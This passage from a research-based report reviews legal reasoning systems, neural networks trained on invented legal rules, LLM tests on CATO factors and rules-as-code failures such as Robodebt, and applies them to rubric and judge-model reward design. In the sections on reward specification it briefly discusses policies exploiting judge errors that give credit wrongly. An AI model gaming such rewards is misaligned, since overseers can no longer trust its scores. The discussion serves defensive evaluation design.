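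VJAP can also argue across issues. A plaintiff with an exceptionally strong position on value can claim a lower standard of proof on secrecy. Grabmair tested VJAP with and without this feature, and also tested a flat sum that used the same kinds of weights but no issues or precedents.

| Method | Leave-one-out accuracy | Accuracy with a fifth of the cases held out |
|---|---|---|
| IBP without knockout factors | 58.7% | 56.2% |
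| Always predict the plaintiff | 61.2% | 61.2% |
| VJAP, each issue on its own | 69.4% | 69.1% |
| VJAP without precedents | 71.1% | 71.5% |
| Decision tree | 77.7% | 83.5% |
| VJAP, full version | 79.3% | 77.9% |
| Flat sum of learned weights | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| IBP, rebuilt by Grabmair | 81.0% | 72.5% |
| VJAP, citing only earlier cases | 84.3% | 82.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 84.3% | 85.1% |

In leave-one-out testing, the flat sum, full VJAP and the rebuilt IBP were within two cases of one another, and one case is worth about 0.8 percentage points. In *Predicting trade secret case outcomes using argument schemes*, Grabmair (2017) ran no significance tests because the collection was small and not a random sample. Grabmair fairly describes VJAP's performance as competitive with common machine learning models, but the flat sums were competitive too. The best version of VJAP could cite only cases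 decided at least a year before the one it was predicting, but it learned its weights from later cases as well, so its predictions were not true forecasts.

IBP's accuracy fell by more than eight points when it had about 97 precedents to draw on instead of 120, while the flat sum's accuracy did not fall. Even with each case divided into issues, IBP needed more past cases than a method that only had to learn weights. Rubric writers who have only a few dozen graded memos may have the same problem.

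IBP's results also depended on small choices. The rebuilt program scored 85.4 per cent on 185 cases from the original collection, and Grabmair could not reproduce the published 91 per cent from the available documentation. The score fell to 79 per cent when Grabmair replaced the program's issue model with VJAP's, which assigns some factors to different issues and requires use of the information even when the defendant obtained it improperly. Lawyers could defend either model. A rubric author who moves a criterion from one group to another makes the same kind of choice, and its effect could be just as large.

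Without its knockout factors, IBP did worse than always predicting the plaintiff. Part of the drop comes from counting abstentions as errors, since its accuracy of 58.7 per cent matches 71 correct answers out of all 121 cases. But the original result also benefited from hindsight. IBP's developers chose the knockout factors partly because plaintiffs did not win when those factors were present, and they seem to have observed this in much the same cases they used for testing.

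### Are issues really separate?

The gap between VJAP's full version and the version that decides each issue separately is twelve cases, which Grabmair takes as strong evidence that courts do not decide a rule's requirements in isolation. If so, a rubric that joins issues with a strict "and" would be stricter than the law.

In *Allen*, the plaintiff won even though all the recorded factors on secrecy and wrongdoing favoured the defendant. VJAP usually predicts the outcome of this case incorrectly, but in other cases it uses *Allen* as a precedent for letting value make up for weak secrecy. The court may have decided *Allen* for a different reason.

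Wrong factors could produce the same pattern. In *Space Aero*, another plaintiff won despite having "no security measures" on its list of factors. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues reread the decision and found that the court had considered the precautions reasonably sufficient in the circumstances. The plaintiff had therefore met the requirement and did not need a stronger showing on another issue to make up for it. Some of the apparent trading between issues may come from factors that describe the facts too crudely, but the tests cannot measure how much.

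Either explanation is a reason to be cautious about hard gating. If one issue can lower the standard on another, a hard gate misstates the law. If the factors are wrong, the gate turns one coding error into a wrong result for the whole case. A flat sum is less sensitive to a single error because the other factors can outweigh it, which may partly explain why it did so well here.

### Repairing the theory or the facts

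Separate work at the University of Liverpool tried to build explicit theories of the decided cases. Chorley and Bench-Capon (2005), in *An empirical investigation of reasoning with legal cases through theory construction*, link each factor to a social value that a decision can promote. Taking security measures, for instance, promotes the value that people should take reasonable steps to protect their own interests. If a precedent implies that one value outranks another, the theory applies that ranking to other factors with the same values, even if no court has compared those factors.

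Chorley and Bench-Capon had tested the idea earlier, on a very small scale, in *Reasoning With Legal Cases as Theory Construction* (2003). They built and refined theories on fourteen cases and tested them on nine more. Theories that applied their rules in order of priority got at most seven of the nine right. Always predicting a win for the plaintiff would also have got seven right.

Chorley and Bench-Capon then replaced the ordered rules with weighted sums. Simply adding up all the factors did not help. They attribute this to weak factors having too much influence when several occur together. The results improved when they used IBP's lists of strong and weak factors, multiplying the weights of the strong ones by ten and dividing those of the weak ones by ten. All three theories that included every factor then got eight of the nine test cases right, but failed on *Space Aero*, one of the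 cases used to build them. The lists came from researchers with a larger collection of cases, which probably included the test cases. A later program, AGATHA, searched for theories automatically and typically decided 27 to 30 of 32 cases correctly. Its evaluation compared search methods, so there is no single version to compare with IBP.

Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues used the same 32 cases to test the program that preceded ANGELIC. The program was a graph of acceptance conditions that they had built from CATO's factors, and it used no precedents. The first version got 25 cases right, three more than always predicting a win for the plaintiff would have. All seven errors were cases that plaintiffs had won. In five of them, the product could be reverse engineered, which one test in the graph treated as decisive for the defendant. After reading the decisions, the researchers added exceptions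 for unique products and for defendants who had used restricted materials, which raised the score to 29.

The researchers could trace five wrong predictions to one condition and see what was missing from it. This is the clearest practical benefit of structure in any of these tests. With a flat sum, they could have adjusted the weight of reverse engineering, but they would not have learned of the two exceptions from the weights alone.

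The remaining repairs are less convincing. In *Mineral Deposits*, the researchers decided that the defendant had used restricted materials after all. In *Goldberg*, they proposed either removing the factor for public disclosure or adding another exception. These changes bring the score to 31, and changing two factors in *Space Aero* would correct the last error. The text of the decision supports each change, but the researchers looked for that support only because the program's result had differed from the court's. In 2003, Chorley and Bench-Capon refused to add a special factor to explain *Mineral Deposits*, calling it "probably dubious practice". Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a reasonably large set of new cases to guard against overfitting the model to peculiarities of the cases already seen.

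Rubric writers can easily make the same mistake. If they adjust the criterion scores of sample memos until the formula matches the experts' overall grades, the match is little evidence of how well the formula will grade new memos. They should settle the criterion scores first, preferably with graders who do not know the overall grades, and set some memos aside for a final test.

### From a list of factors to a text

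All the scores so far depend on factors that people had identified by hand. To reduce this work, Brüninghaus and Ashley, in *Toward Adding Knowledge to Learning Algorithms for Indexing Legal Cases*, developed SMILE, a program that learns to recognise factors in text. They later joined it to IBP so that the combined system, SMILE+IBP, could make a prediction from a short written summary of the facts. Replacing the names of people and companies with their roles, such as "plaintiff", helped SMILE recognise factors, and so did some grammatical analysis. Even so, SMILE was much weaker than IBP and passed its mistakes on to it.

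Small error rates in recognising factors add up quickly. A classifier that recognised each factor nine times out of ten would find all five factors in *Dynamics* only 59 per cent of the time, if its errors were independent. It might also report factors that were not there. Current language models read far better than SMILE did, but a judge model must also recognise factors in text.

Hand coding also made the prediction task easier than it would be for a lawyer with a new client. The coders worked from published decisions, which state who won. Judges write those decisions to justify a result, so the facts they mention tend to support it. Grabmair's rules for unraised issues rely on judges selecting facts this way. If a decision doesn't mention whether the defendant used the information, VJAP treats that issue as undisputed. A memo may omit the same point only because its writer forgot it.

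The evidence is also narrow, because all these tests concern American trade secret law and draw on overlapping sets of cases. Researchers chose the cases in the main collection to cover a good range of issues and factors, so the programs' accuracy of 80 or 90 per cent on it does not estimate their accuracy on trade secret suits in general. Nine of the 121 cases used to test VJAP were also among those Grabmair used to develop it.

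Within those limits, the issue level helped programs apply precedents to more cases and helped researchers locate errors. Programs that used it did not reliably predict winners better than a flat sum with learned weights. This result offers only limited support for flat rubrics, partly because rubric authors usually choose their weights by judgement rather than learning them from a hundred decided cases. The accuracy scores also measured only whether a program named the winner, not whether it was right on each issue.

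Accuracy on past cases is also weak evidence of how well a reward specification will work in training. The parties in these cases did not arrange their facts to suit a prediction program, but training shifts a policy toward whatever answers earn more reward. An error that gives credit wrongly can therefore become common in training even if it hardly affects accuracy on past cases.

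## Controlled tests of whether trained models learn the structure

Prediction tests on real cases cannot show whether a model has learned the courts' rule, because nobody has a complete statement of that rule. Some researchers have therefore invented a rule, generated cases from it, and trained models on the facts and outcomes alone, so that they can compare what a model has learned with the known rule. Rubric authors face a similar problem when they fit weights, or a judge model, to experts' overall grades. The fitted weights or model may agree closely with the grades while relying on different criteria from the experts.

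### A benefit with six conditions

Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, made up a welfare benefit that helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. A claimant qualifies if six conditions all hold:

1. The claimant has reached pension age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
2. The claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
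3. The claimant is the patient's spouse.
4. The claimant is not absent from the United Kingdom.
5. The claimant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The claimant lives within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or further away if the patient is an out-patient.

The age and distance conditions are harder to learn than the others because, in each, the effect of one fact depends on another. Sex matters only for claimants aged between 60 and 65. No fixed weight on distance could express the distance condition, because a long journey rules out the spouse of an in-patient but is required for the spouse of an out-patient.

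Bench-Capon generated 2,400 cases, each with twelve relevant facts and 52 irrelevant ones. Half the claimants qualified. The other 1,200 were split into six groups of 200, one for each condition for qualifying. Everyone in a group failed that group's condition, but their remaining facts were random, so most failed several conditions. Three small neural networks, with one, two and three hidden layers, were trained on these cases. They correctly classified 99.25, 98.90 and 98.75 per cent of 2,000 new cases.

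Bench-Capon tested what the networks had learned about age by giving them claimants who met all the other conditions and varying the age from 0 to 100. The networks with one and two hidden layers approved nearly everyone, including infants. The three-layer network responded to age and sex, but its age threshold was far too low, and it treated the pension ages of men and women as 15 years apart instead of five. It was also the least accurate of the three. All three networks ignored the distance condition.

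The high scores were possible because a claimant who fails one condition usually fails another. Suppose a network has learned every condition except age and distance. It rejects the 800 claimants in the groups for the four conditions it has learned, leaving the 400 in the age and distance groups. Bench-Capon assumes that each of the four learned conditions also fails half the time by chance. Checking them one after another leaves 200 undetected claimants, then 100, then 50 and finally 25. With 25 errors in 2,400 cases, the network scores 98.95 per cent without having learned two of the six conditions.

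When every unsuccessful claimant in the test failed exactly one condition, the networks' scores dropped to between 72 and 77 per cent. After Bench-Capon retrained the networks on data of this kind, the one-layer network's score on these harder cases rose from 72.25 to 97.91 per cent. The retrained networks put the pension age at about 45 for women and 50 for men, both 15 years too low but correctly five years apart. The one-layer network scored 99.25 per cent on the original test both before and after retraining, so the original test could not distinguish the two versions.

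However, someone must already know the conditions to build cases that fail exactly one of them. Bench-Capon suggests that real claims may resemble such data anyway, because people with no chance of qualifying seldom apply, but warns against relying on this.

### More data and narrower tests

Steging and colleagues repeated the experiment with modern software and averaged the results over 50 runs. They added training sets of 50,000 cases because the original networks might have had too little data. They also built one test for the age condition and another for the distance condition, each with 40,000 claimants who met all the other conditions. The table gives the accuracy of the network with one hidden layer.

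| Training data | Ordinary test | Unsuccessful claimants fail exactly one condition | Only age decides | Only distance decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 cases, often several failures | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 2,400 cases, exactly one failure | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 cases, often several failures | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000 cases, exactly one failure | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

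Half the claimants in the distance test qualified, so guessing at random would do as well as the network in the first row. In the age test, refusing everyone would have scored 57.5 per cent, more than that network scored.

The kind of training data mattered more than the amount, though more data also helped. On the age and distance tests, a network trained on 2,400 cases with single failures did much better than one trained on 50,000 cases with several. On the ordinary test, the first network scored 96.1 per cent and the second 99.8, so a developer who chose by ordinary accuracy would have picked the network with the less sound reasoning. Even a score of 99.8 per cent doesn't show that a network has learned all six conditions. A network that ignored age and distance completely would still score about 99.8 per cent, because a random claimant in the replication's data fails the contributions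 condition 81 per cent of the time and the capital limit 70 per cent of the time.

Steging and colleagues also tried a version with only the age and distance conditions and no irrelevant facts. Networks of the same kind then scored about 98 per cent or more on every test, whichever training data they had, so they were capable of learning both conditions. In the full problem, the four easier conditions accounted for nearly all the refusals, which left little to gain from learning age and distance. The irrelevant facts may also have made those two conditions harder to learn.

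Steging, Renooij and colleagues report in *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law* that other learning methods have had similar trouble with this benefit. One program learned highly accurate rules that left out the contributions condition. A more successful project combined rule learning with an expert's explanations of why particular misclassified claimants did not qualify. After six explanations, the only flaw left in the rules was a slightly inaccurate distance threshold. For a rubric, asking experts to explain a few grades that the formula gets wrong may likewise be more useful than collecting many more grades.

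Software that explains a model's decisions is only a partial substitute for such tests. SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods, estimate how much each input contributed to a result. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Rationale discovery and explainable AI*, found that a network could be accurate and rely on relevant features but still learn an unsound rule. For example, a network might give distance a lot of weight without having learned that its effect reverses for out-patients. Similarly, a judge model's written explanation can mention all the right facts without showing that the model combined them correctly.

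### Rules taken from real law

Tests on the Dutch rule on wrongful acts gave a similar result, although the rule involves no numbers and no irrelevant facts. Steging and colleagues first trained networks on 5,000 cases, enough to cover most of the 1,024 possible combinations, and the networks with one or two hidden layers made no errors. Networks trained on only 500 cases still got 98 to 99 per cent of cases right on the ordinary test.

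The researchers then tested imputability, the requirement that the act be attributable to the person, using 128 cases in which every other condition held. The networks trained on 500 cases scored between 91 and 94 per cent. But 87.5 per cent of these defendants owed repair, so a network that ignored imputability would have scored 87.5 per cent. If the errors all concerned defendants who were not responsible, the networks wrongly held 45 to 70 per cent of those defendants liable. Steging and colleagues report a higher figure for the three-layer network, 87.5 per cent, and conclude that the networks largely ignored the condition.

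The training data explain much of this. Any one of three grounds is enough for imputability, so the condition rarely fails. Only 16 of the 912 combinations without a duty to repair fail on imputability alone, and a balanced training set of 500 cases contains about four of them. A rubric criterion that most answers meet has the same problem. A sample of graded memos may contain almost none that fail that criterion alone, so the sample can't show whether the judge model checks the criterion.

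A later study by Steging, Renooij and Verheij, *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, used a larger rule, Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to a fair trial. The study generated artificial cases from a graph of the article's acceptance conditions, with 32 basic factors and five issues. The court finds a violation only if all five issues point to a violation. The study measured performance on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

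Networks trained on 5,000 cases scored 99.49 on the ordinary test, but 93.09 and 94.94 on tests of the two most complicated issues. Training on cases in which at most one issue failed raised those two scores to 98.34 and 99.08, and the ordinary score to 99.90. Single-failure training therefore need not lower ordinary accuracy, although it did in the welfare experiment. The improvement was largest with small training sets, and it persisted when some facts were missing and when the researchers reversed up to about 30 per cent of the facts in the training data. These results are encouraging for rubric authors, because expert grades are likely to be few and inconsistent, but the researchers still needed the full rule to construct the cases.

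### Memos with one mistake

Rubric authors can copy this method. Weak memos tend to be weak in several ways, so a judge model that fails to apply a third of the criteria may still rank them much as experts would. A better test is to take a memo that experts consider sound and make several copies, each with a single mistake. For Harrow's dispute, one copy might place the laboratory work before Corbel's launch, another might cite an invented case, and a third might get the burden of proof wrong. If the reward for a copy does not fall, either the judge model has missed the mistake or the formula gives it too little weight. A few copies with harmless changes in wording would show whether the reward also falls when it should not.

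Editing is harder when criteria depend on one another. In the Dutch rule, breach of a statutory duty affects two conditions, so the researchers had to choose the facts of the imputability test carefully to keep the purpose condition satisfied. If an editor changes a memo's conclusion from "Harrow had a trade secret" to "Harrow had none", the damages calculation no longer fits the rest of the memo. The editor could test the damages criterion separately by changing only a figure in the calculation. The editor could test the dependence by keeping the wrong conclusion about secrecy and comparing copies with and without the damages section. If the rubric treats a correct liability analysis as a prerequisite, adding that section should not raise the score.

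Single mistakes also account for more of the failures as training succeeds. Suppose an acceptable memo must meet six criteria, the judge model does not check two of them, and failures on different criteria are independent. If memos fail each criterion half the time, the judge misses only about 5 per cent of the unacceptable memos, those that fail solely on the unchecked criteria. If the policy improves until it fails each criterion a tenth of the time, that share rises to about 27 per cent, even though the judge has not changed. Agreement with experts at the start of training can therefore overstate how reliable the reward will be later.

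### Language models that have the rules in front of them

The networks in these experiments had to infer a rule from outcomes. A judge model can read the rule in its prompt, which should be much easier. Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested how well language models apply such rules, using CATO's factors and hierarchy. Each problem presented a new case and a precedent as lists of four factors each. The researchers set three tasks, with 253 problems in each:

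- List every distinction between the two cases.
- Decide whether one given distinction can be emphasised or downplayed.
- Find all the significant distinctions, which are those that one side can emphasise and the other cannot downplay.

The prompt for the second and third tasks included the hierarchy and the definitions. As in CATO, one side can downplay a distinction if the case without the distinguishing factor has other support for the same point, and the other side can emphasise it if that case has none. Some links in the hierarchy are weak, and an opposing factor with a strong link blocks the support they provide. Because these rules are exact, a conventional program could compute every correct answer.

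| Model | Lists all distinctions | Assesses one distinction | Finds all significant distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.1% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 100% | 78.7% | 34.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77.1% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.8% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 100% | 30.0% | 0.0% |

The sharp drop in the last column comes partly from the scoring, which gave credit only for exactly the right set. The problem that the paper analyses in detail has four distinctions. A model that assessed each one correctly 79 per cent of the time would get all four right 38 per cent of the time if its errors were independent, which is close to the 34 per cent that the reasoning version of Qwen3 scored. Strict scoring explains much less of GPT-5's result, because the same calculation with 92 per cent accuracy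 gives 72 per cent, three times its actual score. The problems in the third task may also have been harder, because the researchers tailored the problems to each task.

In one error, a single missed link changed the answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b classified identical products as a significant distinction because the plaintiff in the new case could point to them and the losing plaintiff in the precedent could not. It missed that the earlier plaintiff had evidence of invasive techniques, which supports one of the same issues, so the defendant could downplay the difference. A lawyer might dispute the official answer, since how a company obtained information and whether it used that information are separate questions. But the experiment measured whether models follow the stated rules, as a judge must when applying a rubric with a stated structure.

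Most of the models reasoned longer on the problems they got wrong. On the second task, GPT-5 averaged 4,456 tokens (roughly, word fragments) for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of inefficient reasoning, but harder problems may need more reasoning. The pattern also didn't hold for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which used slightly fewer tokens on its wrong answers. The comparison between the two versions of Qwen3 suggests that reasoning helps a great deal.

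All these models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The experiment still supports having a judge model score a rubric's individual criteria and having code apply the prerequisites, exceptions and alternatives. The models compared short lists perfectly but were unreliable at combining many small judgements through a hierarchy, which an ordinary program could do without error. Asking the judge for one overall score that "takes the dependencies into account" would give it the task on which these models did worst.

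### Recognising factors in text

Zhang and colleagues supplied the factors as labels, but a judge model has to find them in prose. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) looked for signs of all 26 CATO factors in three small open models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters. As a language model processes a passage, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of these numbers, to tell whether the passage contained a factor.

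Zhang and Ashley tested the probes on short passages that a language model had written for the purpose. They measured the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random passage with the factor than to a random passage without it, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. For every factor in every model, the best probe reached at least 0.998. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many candidate features. A single well-chosen feature reached at least 0.86 for each factor, and five together reached at least 0.96. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers used the test passages to choose the best layer for each factor.

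A much simpler classifier, which only counted words and pairs of adjacent words, also got nearly perfect scores. The probes could therefore have succeeded by detecting particular phrases, with no representation of the legal idea. In two of the four sample passages for "no security measures", the company kept its specifications "on a shared drive with no access controls", and a third has almost the same wording. The probes' scores show that the activations contain enough information to identify the factor in these passages, but so does a list of the words in each passage. Zhang and Ashley did not alter the features to see whether the output changed, so the scores also don't show that the models use this information when they answer a question.

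One proposed stricter test uses pairs of passages that have similar words but different legal facts. For example, the plaintiff might take the security measures in one passage and someone else might take them in the other. Rubric authors can run the same test on a judge model without access to its activations, by changing who locked the notebook away and checking whether the score changes. Possible and actual reverse engineering would make another good pair, because the two factors bear on different issues but had the same best single feature in the smallest model.

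The passages also give some evidence of how well language models can label factors. One model wrote each passage, a second labelled it independently, and a third settled disagreements. People who checked 220 of the passages without seeing these labels agreed with them on 217. But the researchers had already discarded every passage whose intended factor the models could not confirm, so this agreement applies only to clear examples.

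Real opinions are harder to work with than short passages or artificial cases. Zhang and Ashley cite earlier studies in which language models identified factors in legal texts, but note that full cases are longer than their own passages, contain several factors at once, and spread disputed facts across the evidence and the procedural history. Steging and colleagues used artificial human rights cases because legal experts would have had to label the real ones by hand. They report that models trained on the full text of the human rights court's decisions predict the outcome with about 80 per cent accuracy, but how the models reach their predictions remains largely unexplored.

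Even a short legal memo poses some of these difficulties, because it discusses facts that its writer later rejects. A memo that rejects Corbel's story of reverse engineering may use nearly all the same words as one that accepts it.

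## Reports from encoding law and putting it to use

The researchers in those experiments knew the right rule in advance because they had invented it or written it out in full, but someone who encodes a real statute has no set of correct answers to check the code against. Since the 1980s, academics, companies and governments have written law as code for other people to use. The results include useful websites and hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts.

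### Why few legal expert systems lasted

In the 1980s and 1990s, developers built many legal expert systems, programs meant to advise on a field of law as a specialist would. One covered the time limits in Britain's Latent Damage Act 1986. Another, Split Up, combined expert-written rules with trained neural networks to predict how an Australian court would divide a couple's property on divorce, according to Santosh and colleagues. SHYSTER, which James Popple completed at the Australian National University in 1993, calculated how close a new case was to the leading cases and based its arguments on the nearest ones. It gave each attribute of a case a weight and checked whether the attributes depended on one another. Few people who specify a reward as a flat sum check for such dependence.

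SHYSTER could work in more than one field, and Popple tested it on four areas of Australian case law, but a legal expert had to specify each one separately. Many other developers kept to a narrow field in one country. That made their programs feasible to build but hard to fund, because they had to pay for a specialist's time and could sell the result only to people with that problem. Researchers call the shortage of expert time the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

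The effort needed to encode law is still poorly measured. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) repeats an anecdotal estimate that a proficient coder can encode four or five pages of law a day, and adds that the burnout rate is very high. At that speed, the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act would take one person 15 to 18 working days. Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) made measuring coding time accurately one of their paper's two aims, so the question was evidently still open. A rubric can take more effort relative to its use, because it often serves a single prompt, while an encoded statute serves everyone the statute covers.

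An encoded law becomes outdated when the law changes. The Imperial College nationality program treated a man as the father of his legitimate children only, as the Act then did. Parliament later extended the definition to unmarried fathers who can prove paternity, for children born from 1 July 2006. Under the old program, a child born in London in 2010 to an unmarried British father and a foreign mother who was not settled in the country would therefore not be a citizen. The old rule has to stay in the program alongside the new one, because it still determines whether people born earlier became citizens at birth. An outdated rubric does further harm because it lowers the reward for answers that state the current law, which trains the policy to give the old law instead.

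Some encoded law has lasted where a large market or a government pays for its upkeep. Tax software is the obvious example, and its makers have had decades of releases to correct it. Seven countries, including Australia, France and New Zealand, have explored machine-readable legislation since 2020, according to the OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026). The consultation also warns of duplicated work, inconsistent implementations and dependence on individual providers.

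### JusticeBot

A system can avoid some of these burdens by leaving the hardest judgements to its users. JusticeBot, a website for landlords and tenants in Quebec, opened in July 2021. In *JusticeBot*, Westermann and Benyekhlef (2023) report more than 20,000 uses by May 2023. Almost 90 per cent of visitors came from the website of the province's housing tribunal, which had also supplied past decisions and plain-language explanations.

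Suppose a landlord wants to end the lease of a tenant who often pays late. Quebec's Civil Code allows this if the tenant is more than three weeks behind, or if the tenant is frequently late and the landlord suffers serious injury as a result. On the JusticeBot website, the landlord answers questions about each condition in turn. The Code doesn't define "frequently", so the site shows up to five cases in which a judge found the condition met and up to five in which a judge did not. Seven late payments in twelve months were enough in one case, and two in three months were too few in another. The landlord decides which cases are closest to their own and then sees how judges ruled on similar facts, but the site does not predict the result.

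The developers took the conditions from judges' decisions as well as legislation. They found that judges in bedbug disputes ask whether the landlord responded promptly and whether the tenant cooperated, although neither condition is in the legislation. A rubric writer who worked only from the legislation would leave out both.

The site had 127 questions of law and 146 possible conclusions, but over one 60-day period, 52 per cent of tenants and 52 per cent of landlords chose "Other" when asked about their problem, either because the site did not cover it or because they did not recognise it in the list. User satisfaction is hard to judge because only 35 people completed the survey, 63 per cent of whom said they had received the information they needed. Westermann and Benyekhlef acknowledge that a user who misjudges a vague condition may get inaccurate information, but they do not report how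 often that happens.

Both features would be useful in a rubric. For each vague criterion, the rubric could show a judge model a few ordinary examples that meet it and a few that don't. The judge could also have an "Other" option, so that a sound argument the rubric's author didn't anticipate goes to a person for review instead of scoring zero.

### When several people encode the same law

Programmers can disagree about how to enforce even a speed limit. Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, describes an experiment in which 52 programmers wrote programs to enforce speed limits on one commute. The number and type of tickets varied widely between programs, partly because traffic law was not written for a machine that measures speed continuously. If a driver stays above the limit for ten minutes, a program could issue one ticket or a new one at every reading, and the speed limit doesn't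 specify which.

Experiments in encoding copyright law have produced more exact figures. In late 2020, three legally trained coders translated parts of Australia's Copyright Act 1968 into a logic that handles exceptions and obligations. They encoded four sections without contact, then met for two hours to agree on key terms and separately encoded three other sections. The 2025 evaluation compares their results with those of eight students in Dhaka, who worked in two groups of four after training in a stricter method. The method used fixed sentence patterns for naming each term, such as subject, predicate and object.

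The table shows how much the encodings had in common. A "term" is a basic statement such as "copyright subsists in the work", and a rule combines several terms. For the figures after matching, the researchers disregarded differences they considered superficial, such as two names for the same thing.

| Coders and conditions | Terms, as written | Terms, after matching | Rules, as written | Rules, after matching |
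|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three coders, no contact | 4.3% | 39.6% | 0% | 16.9% |
| Three coders, after agreeing on key terms | 57.6% | 84.9% | 1.0% | 38.7% |
| Two groups, working independently | 46.8% | 58.2% | 18.1% | 37.5% |
| Two groups, monitored by the researchers | 88.9% | 97.5% | 86.7% | 97.3% |

The zero overstates the legal disagreement. Two rules match as written only if all their terms match, so a single difference in naming makes otherwise identical rules count as different. Coders can also write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or two without changing its effect.

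Other differences did affect the law. The Act permits fair dealing for "research or study". One coder treated this as a single condition and another split it up. An Australian court had considered research and study separately, which favours the split. The same section lists matters to which a decision-maker "shall" have regard, and one of the three coders did not record them as obligations. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) explains that people long regarded encoding as a literal translation, and that recent research questions this view. The copyright results support these doubts, because the three coders encoded the same text differently.

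The evaluation reports a drastic improvement from the new method, but its best figures come from the stage when the researchers were monitoring the students. Without monitoring, and on different sections, the groups agreed on 37.5 per cent of rules after matching, about the same as the three earlier coders once they had settled their key terms. Some students also misread the structure of the provisions. There were too few coders for any of these percentages to be a reliable estimate for other projects. The meeting about terms took little effort and still looks worthwhile, and rubric writers could hold one before they divide up the work.

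Labelling facts in cases is no easier. Santosh and colleagues cite a study of human rights decisions in which two legal experts marked the words that mattered to the outcome, and their markings did not match well. Santosh and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people predicted the outcomes of such cases about as well as chance, whether or not they knew the field. If a rubric relies on one expert's labels, the policy may partly learn that expert's habits.

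### Fifteen teams and one bankruptcy provision

Coders can agree on an encoding that is wrong, so Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, checked encodings against settled law. They gave fifteen teams up to five hours to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into an online advice tool. Nine teams had one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student.

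The provision lists debts that survive bankruptcy, including debts for fraud, child support and student loans. A person may have several such debts, and the law applies to each one separately. Only two of the fifteen tools handled them that way, one from each type of team. Some teams thought that a person could escape a debt for fraud by enrolling in school. Other teams' tools stopped asking questions once a user reported owing child support, so they never mentioned possible relief from a student loan.

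These teams invented dependences between conditions that are legally independent, which is the opposite of the mistake in a flat sum, where real dependences are ignored. A rubric writer who has just learned about prerequisites could easily do the same. If a memo deals with two unrelated claims, an error on the first should not reduce its credit for the second.

Student loans survive bankruptcy unless repayment would cause "undue hardship", a phrase that courts interpret through two competing tests. The teams handled it in these ways:

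| Treatment of "undue hardship" | Computer science teams | Teams with a law student |
|---|---|---|
| Left it out, so that no student loan qualified for relief | 1 | 0 |
| Repeated the phrase and let the user interpret it | 6 | 0 |
| Took a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Replaced the courts' tests with stricter, more definite ones | 0 | 5 |
| Told the user to consult a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

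The law students knew the phrase was ambiguous but made it harsher because they believed code needs sharp boundaries. The stricter of the two judicial tests requires courts to consider, among other things, whether the debtor could maintain a "minimal" standard of living while repaying. Many students replaced this with the federal poverty line, which is easy to check, although courts have discharged the loans of people with incomes above it. Someone writing a criterion for a judge model may also be tempted to replace an ambiguous standard with a stricter one that is easier to check.

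Most of the law students' structural errors seem to have arisen when they handed the work over to their partners. Several explained the law correctly in conversation but gave their partners outlines that did not specify what to do about a second debt. In half the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. The one mixed team that got the structure right kept returning to the statute, explained both the law and the code, and ended with instructions written almost as a program.

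The teams did not notice their errors. Of the 19 computer scientists, 16 would have put their tool on a legal advice website and 15 would have let court clerks use it to decide cases. Four of the six law students accepted its use on the website, but none accepted its use by clerks. The participants were students or recent graduates working for an afternoon, so their error rate is weak evidence of how a well-funded company would perform. It may be closer to that of a contractor who has to write a batch of rubrics in a day.

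### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The law based a person's benefit on their income in each fortnight, but the scheme took the annual income that employers had reported to the tax office, spread it evenly across the year, and compared the result with what the person had declared.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, lost the job, and then claimed benefits for 13 fortnights while truthfully declaring no income. Their A$26,000 income for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would count that A$1,000 as undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits and calculate a debt for money they had been entitled to. The average is accurate for someone with a steady wage, but many people on benefits have irregular work.

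The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. People who disputed a debt had to produce payslips that were sometimes years old, and if they could not, the government used the averaged figure. In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court case *Amato v Commonwealth* that averaged income could not establish a debt. By then it had raised hundreds of thousands of wrongful debts, and a class action ended in a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion.

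Robodebt's replacement of an element of the law with a proxy was not a programming error. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the legislation, and that officials went ahead without changing the law. Escher and colleagues cite later assessments that blamed the design on a wish to be "tough on welfare" and to save money. Because the code did what its specification required, the only useful test would have been one against the statute, run by someone with the power to stop the scheme.

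### MiDAS

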